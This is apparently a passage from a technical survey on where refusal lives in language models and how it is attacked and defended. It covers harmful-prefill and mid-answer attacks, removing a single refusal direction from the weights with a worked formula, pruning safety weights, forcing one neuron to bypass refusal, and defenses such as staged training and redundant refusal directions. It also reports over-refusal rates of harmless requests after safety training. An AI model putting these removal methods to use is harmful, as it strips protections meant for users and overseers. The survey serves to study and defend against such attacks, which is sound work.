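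The researchers started from three open models whose refusals had already been removed, so that any safety would come from the new training. Compared with ordinary DPO, staged training lowered the success rate of attacks that begin the model's answer with harmful text from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama 3, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3 and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5. Averaged over five kinds of attack, the rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by about three points at most, and the models refused almost no harmless requests.

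Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training reduced the log probability of each token in a harmful answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training, which means a typical token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. Yet supplying a harmful opening still worked in 15% to 29% of cases after staged training. Making one harmful wording very unlikely doesn't necessarily suppress all the other ways to continue.

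Bach and colleagues go further and correct the model at every token it writes. Their method runs the base model alongside the aligned one and lowers the score of any token that the base model rates more highly than the aligned model does. Against short harmful openings, this cut the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 from 47.5% to 0.2%. Eight of nine benchmark scores moved by no more than 1.2 points, and the ninth, a test involving toxic language, fell by 4.7. The main drawback is having to run two models at once. To avoid this, they also trained a similar correction into the weights, which reduced attack success rates by 48% to 98%.

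A safeguard can act throughout an answer and still affect only a small set of requests. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and finds that it diverges sharply from the original model throughout its answers to safety-related requests, but very little on general ones. As in the toy layer, this keeps the loss of quality small but leaves a difference between the two groups of requests that an attacker with the weights could look for.

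### Harm that starts later in the answer

Extending the safeguard to the first hundred tokens helps only if the harmful text begins at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues tested answers that began with a proper refusal, sometimes a long one, and then switched at a random point to a short harmful passage. The aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 continued the harmful passage more than 75% of the time. The tendency to continue the preceding text, which normally keeps a refusal going, led them to do so.

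Lyu and colleagues then compared three ways of giving Llama 2 further safety training. The first trained the model on ordinary refusals. The second, following Qi and colleagues, trained it to recover from a harmful opening. The third trained it to recover from harmful passages at random points, each time choosing the one from which it was least likely to recover. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

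| Training | Harm starts mid-answer | Harm starts at the opening |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Ordinary refusals** | 77–86% | 75–84% |
| **Recovery from the opening** | 18–34% | 4–21% |
| **Recovery from any point** | 3–6% | 7–21% |

The ability to recover from the opening of an answer carries over only partly to the middle. Training on random points in the answer closed most of the remaining gap on Llama 2, with little loss of protection at the opening. But on Gemma 2 it left the opening weaker than the older method did, at 14% to 29% compared with 7% to 23%. Some of Gemma 2's protection seems to have shifted from the opening to later in the answer, rather than increased overall.

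These rates probably overstate the harm. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so a harmless or meaningless continuation would also count. They included ordinary requests in the training to protect quality but report no quality scores, so the effect of this wider protection on quality is unknown.

### Repeating the check along the answer

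Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens before each answer to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Because safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after these tokens, the model's assessment of the request is concentrated there. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer, without changing the model's weights, often makes the model stop and refuse.

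They built two defenses on this. The first pauses the answer at regular intervals, inserts the marker in a separate copy, and lets the model continue that copy for up to 20 tokens to see whether it refuses. The second applies a linear classifier to the model's activation at the marker. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activation's values and stops the answer if the sum is too high. In tests on many model families, such classifiers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Classifiers applied to the latest word of the answer did substantially worse.

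On Gemma 2, with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the first defense refused in 79% to 94% of cases and the second in at least 99.7%. The classifier wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of answers on each of seven ordinary benchmarks, and 0.4% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate filter model took nearly 500 milliseconds for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

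The defense covers the whole answer, so in one sense it spreads the safeguard. But every check depends on the same few marker tokens, and the classifier relies on a single weighted sum at one of them. Repeating the check protects against harm that begins late in the answer, without giving the model a second, independent way to refuse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone running the model can leave the checks out, so they recommend the method for models that a provider hosts.

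### Putting a written decision first

Because the first tokens strongly influence the rest of an answer, a defender can also try to strengthen safety there. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that reasoning models tend to lose their refusal at the start of their reasoning, and it inserts a learned safety signal at that point. This improves safety while preserving general reasoning, but it helps less against some stronger attacks, possibly because they keep the model from recognising the harm at all.

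Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, have the model write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. They designed this for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. In one version, the training reward depends only on whether the decision was right for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless.

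| | Safe replies under attack | General benchmarks | XSTest requests wrongly refused | XSB requests wrongly refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Llama 3.1, original** | 59.9% | 66.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| **Llama 3.1, trained** | 90.4% | 66.8% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| **Qwen3, original** | 46.1% | 65.0% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| **Qwen3, trained** | 93.4% | 64.6% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Ma and colleagues ran the benchmarks without the chat format, so the model never wrote an assessment or a decision. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the safety training left the model's performance intact. The training's drawback appears in the last two columns, which count refusals of harmless requests that look risky. On XSB, the harder of the two sets, both trained models refused more than half.

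Ma and colleagues intend to move the safeguard rather than spread it. The divergence between the trained and untrained models runs through the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades as the reply continues. Of all the changes they tried, leaving the decision out of the format did the most damage, and leaving out the assessment did much less. When they forced the decision to be "refuse", even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time, much as Qi and colleagues' base models did after an apology.

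Training did strengthen the reply somewhat. When the researchers forced the decision to be "comply", the trained models still gave far more safe replies than the untrained ones. In another test, they forced a refusal and then supplied the first words of a harmful reply. A handful of these tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model's safety weakened gradually and took more tokens to undo, but training gave Qwen3 only slightly more protection. Ma and colleagues designed the method for attackers who can write only the user's messages, and they say it fails against attackers who can write far enough into the model's own answer.

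## Refusal that depends on one direction in the model's activations

When a model opens its answer with a refusal, its activations must already differ from those for a harmless request before it writes the first word. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that largely controlled whether it refused.

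### Estimating and removing the direction

Difference in means, the subtraction of averages described in the first section, gives an estimate of the refusal direction. Dividing the result by its length gives a unit vector $r$, which keeps the direction but not the size. Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for $r$. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing other behavior least. Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP to make this estimate inaccurate.

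To remove the direction from an activation $x$, they computed

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r.$$

The product $x \cdot r$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the part of $x$ at right angles to $r$ unchanged.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the averages are (4, 1, 0) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0, 0), so $r$ is (1, 0, 0). A new harmful request produces the activation (5, 2, 1). Its product with $r$ is 5, and removing the direction gives

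$$(5, 2, 1) - 5 \times (1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 1).$$

The removal doesn't change the second and third numbers or whatever the model stores in them. But it also sets the first number to 0 for harmless requests, where it had averaged 1. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) mentions this offset as one drawback of the method, which practitioners call abliteration.

Arditi and colleagues used two tests to check that the direction controls refusal. They first removed it throughout the model and sent harmful requests, to see whether refusal needs the direction. They then added the full difference to the activations of harmless requests, to see whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal. In the example, this addition turns (1, 1, 0) into (4, 1, 0), the harmful average. With the difference added, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health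 benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Neither test shows what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

An attacker needs little beyond the model's weights to do this. They can build the removal permanently into the weights with exactly the same effect. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Unlike fine-tuning a model to comply, the method needs no examples of harmful answers.

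### What removal did to refusals and benchmarks

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. Afterward, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. On a second set of 159 requests, Arditi and colleagues measured attack success rates for six of the models, with and without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's message).

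| Attack success rate | Unmodified, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen 7B** | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| **Qwen 14B** | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| **Qwen 72B** | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

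The modified Llama 2 models still resisted most requests when they were run with Llama 2's system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. But anyone who has the weights can leave the system prompt out.

The effect on ordinary ability was small. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model in each family on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, and no score moved by more than 1.5 points in either direction. By this measure, refusal was highly separable. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

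Some of that loss may come from estimating the direction poorly rather than from real overlap between refusal and truthfulness. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find a refusal direction, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. Across seven newer models, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while removing theirs lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4.

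*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the removal on three newer models and tested their moral judgment on 48 scenarios.

| | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Moral judgment, before | Moral judgment, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 57.5% | 0% | 75.0% | 79% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
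| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 90.0% | 47.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% |

Removing the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 only halved refusals and also damaged the model's moral judgment. Removing random directions of the same size left its moral judgment score at about 75%, so the damage was specific to the refusal direction.

Reblitz-Richardson traces this to what each model's refusals depend on. The test swapped activations between matched requests, first in full, then only the part that carries moral content. On OLMo, the partial swap reproduced 24% of the full swap's effect on refusal and 66% of its effect on moral judgment. On Llama, the figures were 85% and 79%. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem to overlap much more on Llama, which should make refusal harder to remove without damaging moral judgment.

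This comparison covers very few models, and the partial removal on Llama may be specific to this edit. Young cites another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in which an attacker who tried many single-direction removals and kept the best one succeeded 99% of the time.

Attackers without the weights can sometimes suppress the same signal through the input. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of optimised text that got past Qwen 1.8B's refusals. Adding it to harmful requests reduced the model's activations along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length had little effect. They tested only this one string on one model.

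### Whether low cost produced the single direction

Standard safety training doesn't require refusal to depend on a single direction. Subtracting the averages always gives exactly one direction, however the model represents refusal, so only the removal tests show that refusal depends on it.

Some evidence fits the idea that pressure to preserve quality caused the concentration. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small models on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and subject were unsafe, and ran similar tests on Llama models. Safety training changed the weights minimally, and the change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, separating them from safe ones. This resembles the toy layer in the first section, where the developer changed a weight that ordinary requests didn't use.

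Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pattern in OLMo 3. The refusal direction was among the 10% of directions along which the model's activations varied least. Before safety training, the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests lay along a direction where activations varied much more on ordinary text. Training therefore seems to have put refusal along a direction that the model uses little when processing ordinary text.

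Training also seems to have created most of this direction. OLMo's directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.155, which is above chance but low (identical directions score 1, and directions at right angles score 0). *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also finds very low similarity between a base model's refusal direction and those of its trained versions.

But pressure to preserve quality explains only which directions training avoids. If harmless requests left ten directions unused, refusal could spread across all ten without affecting ordinary answers, so something else would have to explain why it depends on only one.

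One candidate is that sample refusals tend to begin in the same way. To make "I" more likely as the first word, training pushes the final activation in the direction that raises the score of "I". If every sample refusal begins with "I", every harmful request gets much the same push. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures this concentration with a quantity called stable rank. If the rows of a matrix $M$ are a set of vectors, their stable rank is

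$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2},$$

which is their total squared length divided by the part that lies along their strongest direction. It equals 1 when all the vectors lie on one line and rises as they spread out.

Labunets proves that the stable rank of the first words that training aims at is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals begin with "I", and 4 if four first words are equally common. The activations follow this formula less exactly, because the rest of the model also shapes them.

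Labunets tested the idea by training versions of OLMo 2 1B to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions, using sample refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words. Labunets compared the versions once each refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave the activations a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals. The experiment used one small model and did not test removing several directions. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defense.

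Repeated answers may also have contributed to the simple pattern Jain and colleagues found, because the correct answer to every unsafe input in their artificial language was the same special token. The two explanations could both be right, with quality pressure determining where refusal is located and repetitive training data determining how few directions it uses. None of these experiments includes a direct test, which would train the same model with weaker and stronger penalties for changing harmless answers, keep the refusals fixed, and compare the results.

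The refusal direction tends to survive further training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested several methods of further training on four model families, and all but one method appeared to leave the original direction working.

### Cones and categories of refusal

Other researchers dispute that refusal has only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues extended their search to whole cones of directions. If $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are directions at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

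$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. The search looks for a cone in which every direction controls refusal. Adding any of them should make the model refuse, and removing any of them should make it comply without affecting harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in each cone got worse, especially in smaller models.

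Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Suppose refusal depends on two numbers, 3 and 2, and the next layer adds the first to the second, raising the second to 5. If an attacker sets the first number to 0, the second stays at 2 instead of rising to 5. Wollschläger and colleagues found this interference between refusal directions at right angles. They therefore defined two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other just as strong in every layer.

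*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some involved danger or crime, and others involved incomplete questions, professional advice or things a chatbot cannot do. In Gemma 2, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

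Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At the main strength tested, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made Gemma refuse. One made it say that it isn't human, for example, and another made it warn about the law.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues measured the share of existing refusals that disappeared when they removed each category's direction, and when they removed a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories.

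| Refusals that disappeared | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Median of the 11 category directions** | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| **Most effective category direction** | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| **Mixed direction** | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures for single categories are hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals and left mainly refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. But in both results, one category's direction missed many refusals of other kinds.

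A small example shows how removing one mixed direction can stop refusals when removing a single category's direction does not. Suppose the activation for each kind of refusal contains one number shared by all refusals and one specific to that kind. Three kinds of refusal then produce (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between any two is 0.5, within the range that was typical for Gemma. Removing the first direction from the second activation gives (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0), so half of the shared signal remains, which may be enough for a refusal. Averaging the three gives the mixed direction (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and removing it from any of them reduces the shared number to 0.

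When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they similarly found a small core of features that appeared across all kinds of refusal, and many others that appeared in only one or a few. An attacker can therefore ignore most of the variety and remove the shared part.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can also represent a request as harmful in its activations without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the answer. They found that harmful requests clustered together at the request token whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while requests at the formatting token clustered by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions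 was only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Moving the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "no" to "certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction generally left it at "no". Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test and reversed 33% of a Qwen model's replies. An apparent effect on Llama 3.1 did not reappear in a more carefully controlled version of the test.

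Some attacks reduce the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a related failure in some languages with less training data, where the model's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but the model often doesn't refuse.

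Zhao and colleagues used the surviving signal to build a detector. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model, caught 17.8%. A provider that hosts the model could use such a detector to block requests even when an attack has stopped the model from refusing. *HARC* (2026) instead trains models to link the two directions more closely.

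### GPT-OSS-20B and the uneven record of newer models

GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson estimated its refusal direction in three ways and tested each on new requests covering many kinds of harm. Removing the direction estimated at the end of the prompt eliminated 4% of refusals without making the answers incoherent. Removing the one estimated at the last token of the reasoning eliminated none. Removing the one based on the average over the reasoning eliminated 88%, but only by making the model produce incoherent text, so measuring refusals alone would have made the removal look successful.

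Reblitz-Richardson suggests that GPT-OSS's refusals are spread across its reasoning, so no one direction captures them. But the experiment tried only three directions, one at a time, so another direction or a combination might have worked. Low variation alone can't make refusal removable, because GPT-OSS's refusal signal, like OLMo's, lies along directions in which activations vary very little.

The model was still vulnerable to attacks on its reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that presented harmful requests as legitimate, the model complied with 6 of 10 requests that it otherwise refused, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat of the test. Supplied reasoning that presented harmless requests as harmful made it refuse all seven that were tested. Spreading the decision to refuse across a model's reasoning may therefore protect refusal from the removal of one direction, but expose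 it to anyone who can write part of that reasoning.

Newer models are not consistently harder to modify. Young compared five newer open models with their predecessors, using the same removal methods and search limits, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests each modified model still refused. After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. Only OLMo's increase clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Gemma's increase came from requests for malicious code, and the newer Gemma was easier to modify on the public test sets.

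Young also tested a method that adjusts the weights without first estimating a refusal direction. With that method, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. A model can therefore resist one removal method but not another.

### Why several directions may not provide redundancy

A refusal mechanism can use several directions and still fail when an attacker removes one. Suppose three directions each add 4 to a refusal score, for a total of 12. If the model refuses only when the score exceeds 10, removing any one direction lowers the score to 8 and the model complies. If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 3, the directions are redundant because any one is enough for refusal, so an attacker has to remove all three.

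Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that each disable refusal when removed, so a five-dimensional cone gives an attacker more directions to choose from. Joad and colleagues' categories fail together because they share a core. The harmfulness signal isn't a backup if the model can register harm and still comply.

Having many components doesn't guarantee redundancy. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in OLMo 3 contributed specifically to the refusal signal. The top ten heads accounted for 45% of the total, and the top 67 for 80%. But removing one direction from the weights eliminated every refusal in the test, because all these heads write to that direction.

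The best evidence of separate mechanisms comes from the directions that met Wollschläger and colleagues' stricter definition of independence. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made attacks more successful, as expected if the mechanisms are partly separate. But removing them worked better than removing the single difference-in-means direction only once four were removed, so they were at best weak backups for it.

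Joad and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Prakash and others found refusal features that stay inactive until something suppresses earlier ones, so they could act as real backups. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training is designed to create such backups.

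## Safety that depends on a small share of neurons, heads or experts

Removing a refusal direction affects every layer, so it doesn't show which parts of the model produce the refusal. To find them, other researchers have changed or switched off individual weights, neurons and attention heads. This is difficult because a model uses many of the same parts to refuse a request as to answer one. Refusing to help with fraud, for example, still requires the parts that process the meaning of the request.

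### Separating safety from usefulness

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that matter for safety but not for anything else. They collected harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, then scored every weight on each set. If $L$ is the model's loss on an answer and $w$ is the weight, the score is the average over the set of

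$$\left|\,w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\right|.$$

This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1.

Wei and colleagues took the weights that scored highest for safety and discarded any that also scored high for usefulness.

They did something similar with ranks, the simple pieces that add up to a weight matrix, each of which adds output in one direction. They removed only the part of the safety output at right angles to the directions ordinary answers use. If ordinary answers use only the first of two numbers and the safety output is (4, 3), the method removes the 3 and leaves the 4.

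On Llama 2 7B, removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. In one case, removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks left accuracy at 58% but raised the attack success rate to 71% for plain harmful requests and above 90% for two stronger attacks.

Accuracy fell much further when Wei and colleagues didn't exclude the useful parts. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores also disabled refusal, but accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing just the top safety rank cut accuracy to 38%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the six tests offer two choices and three offer mostly four, so these models had lost nearly everything the tests measure. A fall from 58% to 50% isn't small either, because it takes away 8 of the roughly 20 points by which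 the model beat guessing.

The parts that mattered most for safety therefore also contributed to general ability. An attacker can still disable the safeguard by removing only the other parts that refusal needed and ordinary answers could do without.

### Neurons and attention heads

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use a larger unit, defining a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix. A safety neuron is one that matters for every harmful request in a sample. They switched off about 0.5% of the neurons in three models and compared the effect with switching off the same number at random. The ability scores below are averages of a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test.

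| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Attack success, unmodified** | 4.2% | 19.0% | 36.7% |
| **Attack success, random neurons off** | 6.0% | 21.9% | 38.6% |
| **Attack success, safety neurons off** | 87.2% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| **Ability, unmodified** | 36.5% | 70.6% | 51.4% |
| **Ability, random neurons off** | 35.6% | 68.4% | 51.5% |
| **Ability, safety neurons off** | 34.8% | 67.6% | 50.3% |

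Losing the safety neurons reduced ability by only about one point more than losing random ones. This is surprising because the definition of a safety neuron doesn't exclude neurons that ordinary requests also need. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also finds that safety neurons are sparse, but it finds that they overlap heavily with the neurons behind helpfulness and suggests this overlap may explain the alignment tax.

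Safety neurons also differ between languages. Zhao and colleagues compared five languages and found that the overlap between any two was typically below 30%. The 0.5% figure comes from tests in English, so it probably understates how many neurons the models use for safety across languages.

Results for attention heads are less consistent. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled one head, about 0.006% of the parameters, and the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered rose from 4% to 64%. On Vicuna, another chat model, the share rose from 27% to 55%. They chose the head separately for each request, so these figures don't show that one head controls all refusals, but the rate still reached 72% when they chose one head for a whole set of requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*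 (2025) also reports that removing a small group of heads disables safety.

By contrast, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that silencing up to 20 safety heads reversed at most one of 39 to 50 refusals in each of three models. Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers disabled the heads. Zhou and colleagues did the most damage when they left a head running but made it spread its attention evenly over the text, and less when they shrank its output. A head that passes on the wrong information may disrupt later layers more than one that passes on nothing.

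In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) got past refusals in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models by changing the value of one neuron in each. Their attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average, about the same as removing the refusal direction from every layer (93%).

Kazemi and colleagues forced the neuron's value in the opposite direction to its normal response, instead of just switching it off. An extreme value adds a large vector to the layer's output, which can overwhelm the other neurons' contributions, so their result doesn't mean that a model stores refusal in one neuron.

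Kazemi and colleagues also examined the base versions of four of the Qwen models. The same neuron already largely separated harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that safety training connected an existing signal to refusal. If so, safety training may need to change little because the model can already recognise much of the harm.

### Measuring the damage instead of counting parts

Wei and colleagues suggest that the sparsity of safety-critical parts could indicate how brittle a model's safety is. But 3% of the weights, 0.5% of the rows and columns, one head and one neuron can't be compared directly because they count different units. A better search might also find a smaller set in the same model.

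Removing a safeguard can also damage the model's other abilities, even when the safeguard depends on few components. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, removing a single rank ruined the model, while removing several carefully chosen ones left accuracy unchanged. Kazemi and colleagues changed the same neuron in two ways. Forcing it to a fixed value lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 8.8 points on average and by 18.2 on the largest Llama model. Adjusting the value to each prompt lowered scores by only 0.6 points on average and succeeded almost as often, at 90%.

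Coalson and Hong instead measured how much accuracy an attacker has to give up. They repeated Wei and colleagues' separation with many cut-offs for what counts as important to safety and to usefulness. Each time, they removed the selected weights and recorded the attack success rate and the accuracy on the same six tests. For each attack success rate, their curve shows the highest accuracy left after any of the removals.

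They drew this curve for four ordinary models and for versions trained to refuse through several independent directions. Three of the ordinary models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% with less than an 8% loss of accuracy. Their redundantly trained versions lost about 19% before the rate passed 85%. Llama 3 8B was the hardest to attack. Its ordinary version reached 88% after a 13% loss, while its redundantly trained version reached only 78% after a loss of nearly 25%.

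These losses are large, because a model that starts at 61% is only about 24 points above guessing. Even if the 19% is a share of the original score rather than percentage points, the model loses about 12 points, or half of that margin.

Unlike a count, the curve shows whether a safeguard is separable. It also puts different units on the same scale. Researchers could use it for neurons, heads, or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

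Coalson and Hong counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't open with a standard refusal, so an attack that left the model too damaged to write sensibly could also count. Getting useful harmful answers might therefore require losing more accuracy than the curve shows. But they tried only one way of choosing weights, and a better one might preserve more accuracy.

### Confining safety on purpose

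Some developers limit safety training to a few parts of the model, partly because it can interfere with other training. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, fine-tuned a Llama model on a sentiment task and on refusals at the same time, and found that the two objectives pulled the weights in conflicting directions in a large share of steps. Safety training that can change only a few weights has less opportunity to disturb the rest.

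Zhao and colleagues' method, SN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons. It used 50 example refusals and took two to four minutes per model, compared with 23 to 43 minutes for circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful output. On three chat models, the success rate averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of prompt attack fell from 65–94% to 2–5%. None of the scores on three ability tests fell.

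Later fine-tuning can still damage these neurons by accident, so Zhao and colleagues' second version trains only the safety neurons that general abilities don't use. After further training on school mathematics, Llama 2's average attack success rate was 26% instead of 41%, and Mistral's was 41% instead of 79%.

As with backdoors in idle neurons, this makes the safeguard harder to disturb by accident but probably easier to remove on purpose. The obvious way to test whether it can be removed on purpose is to switch off the tuned neurons. Prompt attacks and further training on mathematics don't test this.

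A low-rank update limits training in a different way. The developer learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weight matrix, instead of learning a separate change for every weight. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, compared with about a million for a rank-128 update and 8,192 for a rank-one update. The product can still change every weight in the matrix. But a rank-one update changes the matrix's output along only one direction, so removing that direction would cancel the update's entire effect in that matrix.

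Coalson and Hong tried their redundant training with rank-128 updates, which involved about 5% of the parameters. On two models, attack success rates and accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of those from full training. Llama 3 8B answered 97% of harmless requests instead of 95%, and Gemma 2 9B answered 94% instead of 86%. Limiting the update therefore didn't seem to weaken the redundant safeguard, but the comparison tested only four prompt attacks and not the removal of weights or directions.

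Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, leave the main model's weights unchanged. Their "neuron" is a running total kept outside the model. They train a small model from the same family to be safe and run it alongside the main one. At each token they measure how far the two models' predictions differ and update the total:

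$$v_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)v_{t-1} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\,p_{\text{main}}(y) - p_{\text{small}}(y)\,\right|.$$

When $v$ passes a threshold, the software shifts the next token's probabilities towards the small model's and resets the total. The main model rates the request's risk before answering, and this rating determines the size of the shift.

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and the threshold is 1. If the models differ by 0.05 at every token, the total levels off at 0.5 and the software never intervenes. If they differ by 0.3, the software intervenes at the fourth token. Brief, minor disagreements therefore leave the answer unchanged, which helps preserve quality.

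The method reduces the training needed, because a safety-trained model with 1.1 billion parameters can guard Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. However, the provider has to run both models for every token. Shen and colleagues tested the method against prompt attacks. Like any filter outside the model, it doesn't stop someone who has the weights.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Ponkshe and colleagues claim, based on tests of five Llama and Qwen models, that safety has no subspace, or set of directions, of its own. As the candidate subspace, they used the strongest directions of the change in weights between each base model and its chat version.

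In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the chat models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the resulting change that lay within the candidate subspace. This subspace carried more of the effect of both kinds of training than random directions did. A subspace specific to safety should have carried much of the harmful training's effect and little of the mathematics training's.

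The effect wasn't always equally strong for harmfulness and mathematics. On Llama 2 7B, half of the candidate directions preserved about 52% of the increase in harmfulness, while random directions preserved 21% to 25%. For mathematics, the figures were about 60% and 50%. The candidate directions may therefore have been partly specific to safety on that model.
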